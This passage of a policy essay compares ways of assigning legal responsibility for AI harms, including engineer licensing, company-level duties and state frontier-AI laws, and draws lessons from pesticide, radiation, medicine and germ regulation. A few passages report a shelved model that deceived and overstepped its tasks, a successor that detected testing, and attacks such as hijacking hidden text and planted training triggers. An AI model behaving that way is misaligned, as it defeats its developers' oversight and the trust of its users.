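If people are this poor at catching an AI system's mistakes, punishing them for missing one may be unfair, as Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, according to Elish, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control. One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at high altitude suddenly had to. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

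A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits the argument even better. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing its path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

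Vasquez was partly to blame, and Elish's argument doesn't depend on her being blameless. Uber designed a job at which most people would eventually fail, and prosecuting Vasquez gave the company no reason to design a better one. The loan officer could end up in the same position. The officer has four minutes to review a summary and is the only person in the chain named on the refusal.

Supporters of personal responsibility can reasonably reply that someone who will take the blame has a reason to refuse a tool they can't check. Mills similarly argues that in a race to adopt AI, a company may treat fines as a cost of growth, but an individual can't pass on the loss of a career in the same way. This reasoning applies to the manager, who can delay the purchase, insist on tests and decide how many applications each officer handles, but not to the loan officer, who can only object or resign. Vasquez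 had no say in whether Uber switched off the brakes. An Uber executive with a personal legal duty for road testing would have had a say, and might have thought harder about sending out one driver instead of two.

There is some evidence that named managers do hold back. Abarca helped postpone TSB's move once before letting it go ahead, and some people interviewed about the Senior Managers Regime complained that it made managers too cautious. Too much caution can also harm applicants, if a bank rejects an agent that would have treated them more fairly than its own staff. Mills expects clearer guidance to make managers more willing to adopt autonomous AI. Such guidance should also make it easier to blame managers who adopt it without testing. Under the British regime, a bank can still discipline its loan officers when the agent gets something wrong, but the legal duty falls on someone with the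 power to change the officers' job. Arizona's prosecutors could not put such a duty on anyone with that power at Uber.

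## Should duties fall on the engineers or on the companies that build the models?

A bank manager can refuse to buy an AI agent or limit what it does, but has no say in how the developer trained the model inside it. Two American proposals from 2025 would put legal duties on the people or companies that build AI. Sharma, a law professor, wants to require individual AI engineers to hold a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, whatever people use those models for.

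### Licensing the people who build AI

Sharma blames most of the harm from AI on bad engineering. When COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in 2020, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction within months, some in four weeks. Researchers who reviewed the tools found basic errors in training and testing and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using them. Sharma thinks engineers build such tools because they don't know better or because their employers want the product out quickly, and that a licence would help with both.

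Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. University researchers and open-source volunteers would not, just as doctors who only do laboratory research aren't practising medicine. A federal board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the finished model would. The board could also create lower grades of licence, like those that let nurse practitioners do work once reserved for doctors.

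The board and the professional associations would write technical and ethical standards for each field in which engineers apply AI. Sharma's example is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, testing drafts in clinics and inviting public criticism. Sharma considers the existing AI guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the Association for Computing Machinery threadbare by comparison. But six years is a long time in AI, and ChatGPT didn't exist in 2020. Sharma (2023) replies in *Setting a Higher Bar*, a shorter version of the argument, that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. An early rule might forbid people without a basic knowledge of statistics from building models.

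Sharma's main complaint about product rules is that they come too late. By the time a regulator examines a model, the developer has already chosen the data and finished training, and even the developer can't fully explain how the model reaches its answers. Users can often get around safeguards added afterwards. This is a good argument against relying on final inspections or lawsuits, but it is less convincing against the European version of product regulation, which covers the design stage and will set requirements for the training data of high-risk systems.

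### What malpractice would mean

Colleagues or members of the public could report a careless engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could order retraining, impose a fine or take away the licence. People harmed by the product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with the engineer, and no contract could exclude this liability.

Courts judge malpractice by "customary care". In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant was reasonably careful, and it may find that a whole industry's habits are too lax. In a malpractice case, it may ask only whether the defendant departed from what expert witnesses describe as the profession's accepted practices. The defendant may follow a minority view if responsible experts support it. An engineer who used data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz would have no defence, but one who followed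 the profession's standards would be fairly safe even if the model later hurt someone.

For AI products built by large teams, Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to answer for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. The idea comes from the engineer's seal. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to the design, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each team member answered only for their own work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design answers for all of it.

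The licence would also protect engineers from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if this would make the care unsafe. Similarly, if the profession decided that publishing very capable models was too dangerous, Meta couldn't order its engineers to publish them. Employers can replace most engineers in industry who refuse an order, but a licensed engineer's replacement would have to follow the same standard.

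However, the protection works only where the profession agrees. Experts differ on questions like whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and the customary care standard allows for differing views. An engineer who refused to approve the release would be safe from a malpractice claim, but so would a colleague who approved it, as long as responsible experts shared the colleague's opinion. To get the model released, the company would need to find only one such colleague.

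### Keeping the profession open

Economists have mostly found that stricter licensing raises prices without improving the work. Sharma considers their evidence too weak to justify abandoning licences, but accepts that some are absurd. American cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma thinks the case for a licence is strongest where customers can't judge the quality of the work and mistakes hurt outsiders, and both are true of AI.

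Sharma worries that a profession in charge of its own rules will lower its standards, let its members off lightly or keep newcomers out. State medical boards, for example, have too few staff to monitor doctors properly, and doctors have used their control of the boards to limit who may practise. Sharma would therefore give the AI board ample money and at least as many members who do not practise AI engineering as members who do. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accountants. The FTC can already use antitrust law against licensing boards that shut out competitors.

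Sharma expects licensing engineers to increase competition. Engineers would keep their licences when they left a big company, and could show them to investors and customers of their own start-ups. If the government licensed companies or models instead, skilled people would have to gather at the few firms that held a licence. This argument is plausible for a start-up that sells a hiring tool, but licensing engineers would do little for competition in the most powerful models. Those models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and only five to ten American firms produce them, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. A licensed engineer would still need the money for computers, and one who fell out with one of those firms would have few others to go to.

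### Is AI engineering a profession yet?

According to Sharma, the main sceptic is Bryan Choi, another law professor, who objects that the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that this is the best reason to create a profession, since licensing would force engineers to agree on standards.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that courts should defer to an occupation's own customs only if its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if bad outcomes happen even to competent practitioners, and if society can't do without the service. Even competent AI developers have bad outcomes, and they rely on judgement because they choose many of a model's initial settings by trial and error. But Choi finds that the range of choices is fairly narrow in practice and that errors are easier to measure than in conventional software. Choi therefore expects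 AI experts to agree on standards more readily than software experts, and courts could apply ordinary negligence where they agree.

The third condition was the main obstacle for Choi. In the 1930s American legal scholars classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity, because a crash could do terrible damage and few people yet needed to fly. Choi recommended treating AI the same way in the near term, under strict liability, where the builder pays for the harm even if it was careful. Choi expected this to change as AI became part of ordinary life. Everyday use of AI has grown quickly since 2024, so by Choi's own reasoning the argument for strict liability is now weaker.

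Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether malpractice law requires licensing. Sharma believes that courts won't apply customary care to AI engineers unless they are licensed. Choi replies that courts first applied it to doctors when medicine had little prestige and no settled system of training. If Choi is right, judges could start treating AI engineers as professionals without waiting for Congress to set up a board, though there would be no tribunals and no power to revoke a licence.

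### The exam that 81 people took

American engineers have already tried to license people who write software. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a licensing exam in software engineering. The Texas licensing board and several engineering societies had helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took the exam over its first five sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

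Most programmers didn't need a licence, even in Texas, so they had little reason to sit the exam. The episode is therefore weak evidence against Sharma, who wants a compulsory licence. It also weakens the objection about standards, since the engineering societies agreed on what a software engineer should know. But it shows that employers didn't value the qualification enough to ask for it. Congress would have to impose an AI licence on companies that have always done without one, and that fought off licensing for their other engineers decades ago.

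### What could the engineer sign for?

Suppose Congress adopted Sharma's plan, and a licensed engineer had to seal the general-purpose model inside the bank's lending agent. The engineer in Kansas City could have checked the drawings of the complete walkway, but this engineer would never see the complete agent, because the vendor writes its instructions after the model is sealed and a fourth firm supplies the payslip checker.

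The model engineer's seal could still cover how the team chose the data, whether the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, how well the company protects it from theft, and whether the documentation accurately describes its weaknesses. These are worth certifying because thousands of products share them. But the engineer couldn't say whether a British lender's agent would treat self-employed applicants fairly.

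Sharma's plan provides for a second signature, because the vendor also builds a commercial AI product and would need licensed engineers. Under the Hyatt rule, the vendor's engineer would be responsible for the whole agent, including a model they can't inspect. Structural engineers accept a similar position when they rely on published figures for the strength of steel. But steel doesn't change after the engineer signs, whereas a developer may update its model every few weeks. A careful engineer might sensibly seal the agent for only one version of the model, but the agent would then need a new seal after each update.

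The licensing plan is hardest to apply to the bank that connected three office agents itself. The harm there came from one employee, who told the letter agent to send each applicant the right letter. If giving an agent instructions counts as AI engineering, much of the office workforce would need a licence. If it doesn't, no licensed person took part in the step that turned office software into a credit assessor. The board could reserve lending decisions for qualified people, as Illinois does with therapy, but that would license the lender's staff, not the engineers.

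Automation makes it harder to decide which work an engineer may seal. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the leading developers are trying to automate large parts of AI research. Texas engineers may seal only work that they did or directly supervised. A board would have to decide what supervision means for an engineer whose AI agents wrote most of the code overnight.

### Why a computing threshold is a poor trigger

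Ball and Ramakrishnan share Sharma's doubts about regulating finished models, but they would place the duties on companies. Their proposal covers only the risks of the most advanced systems, such as models deceiving their developers or helping with large cyberattacks. They begin by criticizing the usual trigger for regulation, the amount of computing used to train a model. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

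In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. It performs better when it has longer to think, but a training threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many of the largest models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered it. Computing also gets cheaper, so any fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models too.

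How to count the operations is also open to argument. Suppose a developer's final training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations. An earlier run that failed took 1 × 10^25, and another model used 1.5 × 10^25 to write artificial training examples. The total is 8 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26, depending on what the law counts, and only the second figure exceeds the threshold. Developers would have an incentive to use the method that gives the lower total, and different states might require different methods.

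A better count wouldn't solve everything, because some dangers don't belong to any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to review releases. It might also own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does, and the danger would come from letting them work together. If the law instead covered only models that prove dangerous, developers would have a reason not to look for dangers.

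Ball and Ramakrishnan also do not want regulation to begin with uses. If a developer trains a model that deceives people, the developer's customers are unlikely to notice, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use can also cover far more than intended. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to assess the impact of AI that materially affected someone's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this could include advertising a job on social media, because the platform's software decides who sees the ad.

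### Treating AI companies more like banks

Their alternative applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing. The companies at the top of the industry change more slowly than their models do, so legislators wouldn't need to revise the trigger as often. The trigger would also exclude start-ups.

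This draws on a comparison with finance. American law regulates drugs mainly one by one, because a company's later conduct is unlikely to make a batch it has already shipped more dangerous. A bank's customers depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. American regulators therefore apply many rules to the bank itself, often based on its size.

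A widely used AI system is more like a bank account than a pill because its developer has to keep watching for attacks. Users may try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, a web page may contain hidden text that hijacks an agent reading it, and someone may have planted a secret trigger in the training data.

The approach also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one, which is a problem for the AI Act. A covered company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. The comparison with banking is imperfect, however, because regulators can measure a bank's capital against its likely losses, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI company is. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and think the main purpose of the rules for now is to gather the information.

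How strict the rules should be is left open, with possibilities ranging from publishing safety information to inspections like those at nuclear power stations. One option in between is to make each company appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

### Who would escape

In the lending example, only the model's developer would be near $1 billion. The bank, the vendor and the fourth firm would have no duties under these rules, and the developer would have none concerning loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend this, since they leave narrow systems and everyday harms to other laws. Their proposal therefore competes with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but hardly at all with its high-risk rules for lenders.

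In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht supports rules on companies and is more candid about the drawbacks. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to criminals, and Leicht argues that separate rules for each field would count the harms in that field but ignore the benefits in others. Leicht accepts that fewer product rules would mean some scams and other harm that regulators could have prevented. But regulators can sometimes prevent harm in one field without losing benefits in another. For example, they can make a lender test its agent for discrimination without changing the tutor, because the duty applies to how the lender uses the model.

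The line between large and small companies raises other problems. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the line, but American courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the top, the split would be easy to spot. Companies that really are smaller are harder to deal with. A lab that spends $900 million this year may be able to build what only the leaders could build two years ago, and that model may be good enough to help a terrorist. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting essential infrastructure, and doubt that strict controls on possessing powerful models would work without cooperation between governments.

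### How named officers dropped out of the state laws

California and New York have since combined the two triggers. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded new lab could therefore spend $2 billion on training, sell nothing, and owe only the lighter duties. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, it would be fully covered.

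California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under section 22757.12 of the *Business and Professions Code*, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover testing, security, the use of outside assessors and "internal governance practices", but the state prescribes no particular standards for any of these, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

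New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger.

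Neither law requires a company to name anyone who is responsible for safety, although earlier drafts in both states did. One draft of SB 1047 in the California Legislature would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The final version kept the signed statement but dropped the perjury penalty. Developers would also have had to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, had a similar requirement. It also prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains neither provision and instead requires developers to register three people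 to answer officials' questions.

| Rule | Whom the company must name | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early draft | A senior officer who certifies compliance | Perjury, for a false certificate |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Senior staff responsible for compliance | None |
| SB 53, in force | Nobody | None |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | Three contact people | None |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | People with four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk | None |

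New York's maximum fine for a company's repeated violation also fell, from $30 million to $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

SB 53 gives staff some protection. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for critical safety incidents who report substantial dangers to the authorities. These employees are in much the same position as Europe's data protection officers, who can warn people but can't stop anything.

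Some companies have named officers voluntarily. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the release of a model with dangerous new abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the company's safety advisers less power. They make recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision.

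The state laws give these promises some force, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework. If the framework requires an officer's approval, the company can't legally skip that approval. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### Can insiders stop a release?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the plan. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier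 AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

No American law made OpenAI do this, so the company's own standards evidently had some effect. They may have worked partly because the safety staff and the business agreed, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either. The episode doesn't show whether Jain could have blocked the model against the chief executive's wishes. The commercial cost was also limited because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The new model behaved better in simulated office work, but its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), recorded more signs that it could detect when OpenAI was testing it.

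Other insiders concluded that they couldn't change enough from within. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports a surge of public attention.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, and it could point to GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence. Robinson knew the safety process much better than outsiders do, but one person's account of a company they have just left is hard to check.

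Anthropic took a larger step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A pause by one company has little effect while its rivals continue.

The people who slowed things down ran the companies or had their leaders' agreement, and those who disagreed could only leave. If a European medicine maker's only Qualified Person resigned in protest, sales would stop until the company found another. Coxon's and Robinson's resignations had no such effect because no law required their companies to fill those jobs. If New York had kept its 2025 wording, OpenAI would have had to name someone senior to replace a responsible officer who left.

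## How has the law handled other general-purpose things whose danger depends on use?

The engineers and companies that build a general-purpose model don't decide what customers do with it. American lawmakers faced the same problem earlier with pesticides, radioactive materials, medicines and dangerous germs. Each time they chose roughly the same arrangement, sorting the materials into tiers that determine who may possess them and making a qualified person responsible for their use. These tiers mostly restrict buyers, whereas medical device classes mostly determine how much a maker must prove before selling.

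| | What the tier settles | What the qualified person decides | How information reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Who may buy and spray the product | When, where and how to spray, within the label | A legally binding label and state training |
| Radioactive materials | Whether the holder needs a licence, and how hard it is to get | Whether work is safe enough to continue | Device labels, licence conditions and staff training |
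| Medicines | Whether a patient needs a prescription | Who gets the medicine, and for what illness | A label written for doctors, journals and pharmacists |
| Dangerous germs | Which laboratories and staff may have them | Whether the laboratory is following its safety and security plans | Federal rules, transfer paperwork and inspections |

### Weedkillers for certified users

Anyone can buy glyphosate, the active ingredient in the original Roundup, at a garden centre, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reserves paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill a person with a single sip, for certified applicators. Congress created this division in 1972, when it told the EPA to classify a pesticide as "restricted use" if it could do unreasonable harm even when people followed the directions.

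The states train and certify applicators under plans that the EPA approves. Farmers who spray their own land usually face an easier test than people who spray for a living. An uncertified worker may spray some restricted products under a certified applicator's "direct supervision", but the 1972 law lets the supervisor be elsewhere if they are available when needed.

The same law made it illegal to use any pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label. The EPA can therefore set conditions on a pesticide's use as well as its sale, and applicators use their own judgement within those conditions. Farmers who break the rules face light penalties, normally a warning for a first offence, and Congress originally capped civil fines for later offences at $1,000.

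### Smoke detectors, gauges and hospitals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most states divide the holders of radioactive material into three groups. A household with a smoke detector, which contains a speck of americium, needs no licence. A brewery that uses a radioactive gauge to check whether its cans are full holds a general licence, which it gets automatically by buying an approved device. It must keep the label on the gauge, test it for leaks, report its loss and appoint someone who knows the rules. A hospital that treats cancer with radiation needs a specific licence, and must describe its equipment, procedures and staff training to get one.

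The hospital must also appoint a radiation safety officer, who accepts the job in writing. Qualified doctors choose the treatments, and the officer runs the safety programme. Federal rules require the hospital to give the officer enough time and resources, and the authority to stop unsafe work. Europe's data protection officers lack that authority.

General licences are easy to get, and people forget that they hold them. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sampled general licensees in the 1980s, about 15% couldn't account for all their devices. In 2000 it adopted a rule requiring holders of the more dangerous devices to register them every year.

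Specific licences depend on the regulator checking the applicant properly. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had invented a company and obtained a genuine NRC licence within 28 days, without a visit. They altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and arranged to buy 45 gauges, which together held enough material for a small dirty bomb. They also applied in Maryland, but withdrew the application when state officials wanted to inspect the premises first. The NRC has since tightened its checks.

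### Medicines prescribed for something else

As with medical devices, American doctors may prescribe a medicine for illnesses that aren't on its label. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of American prescriptions for common medicines in 2001 were off label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy medicine, the off-label share was 83%.

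Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that about 12% of their new prescriptions were off label. Patients had 19.7 harmful reactions per 10,000 months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. After adjustment for other differences, the off-label rate was 44% higher. But where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the risk was about the same as for an approved one. A qualified person's judgement can therefore safely replace the regulator's when that person has good information, which most off-label prescribers in the study didn't have.

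Information about a drug's off-label uses is scarce partly because nobody has to produce it. The manufacturer has to test the drug only for the uses it wants to put on the label. Some companies have illegally promoted off-label uses, and in 2004 the company that made gabapentin agreed to pay $430 million for doing so.

For a few medicines, the regulator also restricts who may prescribe them. When the United States approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, it required doctors, pharmacists and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors soon prescribed it mainly for cancer, but the precautions still applied because they depended on the danger to a foetus, not on the illness being treated.

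### Laboratories that keep dangerous germs

In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post, using the name of the laboratory where he worked. Congress responded with rules on transfers of dangerous germs and toxins. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed germ or toxin. A laboratory that holds one must now register with the federal government, the FBI checks everyone who has access, and transfers need advance approval.

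Each laboratory names a "responsible official", who must pass the FBI check, have authority to act for the institution and be physically present there, not just reachable by phone. The official makes sure the laboratory follows the rules, has it inspected every year and reports any theft, loss or release, but scientists still choose the experiments.

The regime controls access strictly but protects less well against mistakes or malice by people who already have access. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. In 2015 the Army discovered that one of its laboratories had for years sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories, wrongly believing that radiation had killed it. The rules did not cover dead anthrax, so the recipients had no reason to take precautions. Nobody is known to have fallen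 ill.

In all four regimes, the responsible person answers for one patient, field or building, but some harm comes from many uses combined. A doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic may do that patient no harm, but millions of such prescriptions breed bacteria that the drugs can't kill. American farmers had the same problem with dicamba, a weedkiller that kept damaging other people's crops after the EPA restricted it to trained people.

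### How dicamba came to be sprayed in summer

Farmers have used the herbicide dicamba since the 1960s. It kills nearly every kind of broad-leaved plant, including soybeans, tomatoes, grapes and oak trees, and it can turn to vapour and travel a mile or more. Farmers therefore sprayed it mostly in late winter or early spring, before the crops came up. *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes in detail what changed.

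By the early 2000s many weeds had become resistant to glyphosate. Monsanto bred soybeans and cotton that could survive dicamba, so farmers could spray it over the growing crop. The company and two rivals also developed versions of dicamba that evaporated less. The seeds and the sprays needed approval from different agencies. The Department of Agriculture cleared the seeds in 2015, and farmers planted about 1.7 million acres of the soybeans in 2016. The EPA did not approve the new sprays until that autumn, and some growers illegally used the old ones in the meantime.

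The EPA expected its label to "eliminate any offsite exposures". The label set limits on wind, rain, sprayer speed and the distance to the edge of the field. In 2017, the first legal season, state agriculture departments investigated 2,708 complaints, and university scientists estimated that drift had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans, about 4% of the national crop.

Monsanto blamed the damage on older dicamba products sprayed on nearby cornfields. The court didn't believe this, because farmers had used those products on corn for decades with few complaints and had been using them less. The EPA limited use of the new products to trained people and added conditions each time the problem returned.

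| Season | Main federal conditions | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Label limits on weather and distance, no certificate needed | 2,708 complaints |
| 2018 | Certified applicators or workers they supervise, special training, daylight only | About 1,400 complaints |
| 2019 | Certified applicators only, shorter hours, deadlines after planting | 1,345 complaints |
| 2021 | Further limits from the EPA's October 2020 approval | About 3,500 incident reports |

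The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because EPA (2021) also counted reports from manufacturers, the public and campaign groups. But the agency found little change in the number, severity or spread of incidents after its 2020 measures. Most damage is never reported to officials. The EPA had estimated that it received reports of one incident in 25, which would imply nearly 90,000 incidents in 2021.

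Fruit growers in Iowa have practical reasons not to report weedkiller drift, according to Michigan Public's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026). An inspector may take a week to arrive, and by then the chemical may be undetectable. Growers also have to go on living next to the farmer they accuse, and one argument over dicamba in Arkansas in 2016 ended in a killing.

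### Did training help?

Most of the fall in complaints under the 2018 rules came from two states that had added rules of their own. Complaints halved overall, although farmers planted 56 million acres of resistant crops, up from 27 million. Arkansas and Minnesota account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,300 fewer complaints. Arkansas banned spraying over the crop from mid-April to the end of October, and complaints there fell from 986 to 200. Minnesota banned it after 20 June and on days hotter than 85°F, and complaints fell from 250 to 29. In Illinois, which added nothing to the federal label, complaints rose from 245 to 330.

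Complaints in the remaining states combined fell by about a fifth. Training may have contributed, but many farmers had also resorted to buying resistant seed to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying, which left fewer vulnerable soybeans to damage. Arkansas later provided some further evidence that the timing of spraying mattered. It allowed June spraying in 2021 for the first time since 2017, and by mid-July dicamba complaints were 150% higher than a year earlier, according to DTN's *Herbicide Injury on the Rise* (2021).

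Certified applicators had trouble obeying the label even when they tried. The version for 2019 and 2020 was forty pages long. Two Purdue University specialists calculated that, under the earlier and looser label, a farmer near one of the university's research stations could have sprayed legally for 47 hours in June 2018, with eight hours or more on only two days. A Kentucky grower with sensitive crops on every side of his field could never spray legally, because the label required some wind but prohibited spraying when it blew towards those crops. He told the EPA that some violators in his area regarded fines as "the cost of doing business".

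Dicamba might have injured crops even if every farmer had followed the label. Oseland, Bish and colleagues (2024), in *Atmospheric deposition of dicamba herbicide can cause injury to sensitive soybean*, collected rainwater every week at 12 sites in Missouri during the 2019 and 2020 seasons. They put their collectors at least 365 metres from the nearest field where anyone might spray dicamba, too far for droplets to blow. The rain regularly contained dicamba, and at the worst sites, in the south-east of the state, it contained enough to injure ordinary soybeans. The amount depended heavily on how many farmers nearby grew resistant crops and on how still the air was. Oseland and colleagues point out that a product label can hardly address either.

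Someone spraying the herbicide dicamba can check the wind over one field, but not how much vapour forty other farms have already put into the air. Investigators often cannot find out afterwards who was to blame. In DTN's *Dicamba Data Download* (2019), two weed scientists describe investigations where the injury was obvious but so many people had sprayed that no culprit could be identified. Holding a person responsible requires linking that person's decision to the harm, which was not possible in these cases.

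Some victims sued the manufacturers instead. In 2020 a Missouri jury found Monsanto and BASF liable for negligent design and failure to warn, and awarded the owners of the state's largest peach farm $15 million in damages. Some farmers have tried cooperating. Kevin Johnson, an Illinois soybean farmer, told Michigan Public that his family and their neighbours coordinate which resistant varieties they plant so that nobody's field is exposed.

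### Two court defeats and a fourth approval

In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the approvals then in force. It held that the EPA had understated the damage and ignored evidence that users couldn't follow the label. The court also held that the EPA had not considered the pressure on neighbours to buy resistant seed or the harm to relations in farming communities. The EPA's inspector general later found that political considerations had influenced the approval and that senior managers had altered scientists' analyses.

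The EPA approved the products again that October. In February 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona cancelled those approvals too, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), because the agency had not given the public notice and a chance to comment. For the 2024 season, the EPA let farmers use up stocks already sold or in the supply chain, but nobody could legally spray dicamba over growing soybeans or cotton in 2025.

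The EPA issued a fourth set of dicamba registrations on 6 February 2026, which expire after two years, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. The new label halves the yearly limit to one pound per acre, prohibits spraying at 95°F or above, and doubles the amount of an additive that reduces evaporation. EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* describes these as the strongest protections in the agency's history. Only certified applicators may use the products, and they must train every year and record each application.

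Weed scientists told Michigan Public that the rules are stricter in some ways and looser in others. The EPA dropped the federal ban on post-June spraying, which is odd given what happened in Minnesota and Arkansas. Its temperature limit serves some of the same purpose but is ten degrees higher than Minnesota's. Illinois and Indiana have kept their own June cut-off dates.

The groups that won the earlier cases have sued again in the Ninth Circuit, with briefs due in May and June 2026. The first approval, in 2016, expired before the judges ruled on their challenge, and the same could happen in 2028. One of the groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, published government records in September and argues they indicate that the EPA offered Bayer, Monsanto's owner, a choice of stricter and looser restrictions. Its *Trump EPA Encouraged Dicamba-Maker Bayer to Recommend How Its Controversial,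 Drift-Prone Pesticide* (2026) describes the final rules as close to those Bayer picked. The group is a party to the lawsuit, and regulators often consult manufacturers, but the records may make the new limits harder to defend.

### AI models for vetted users

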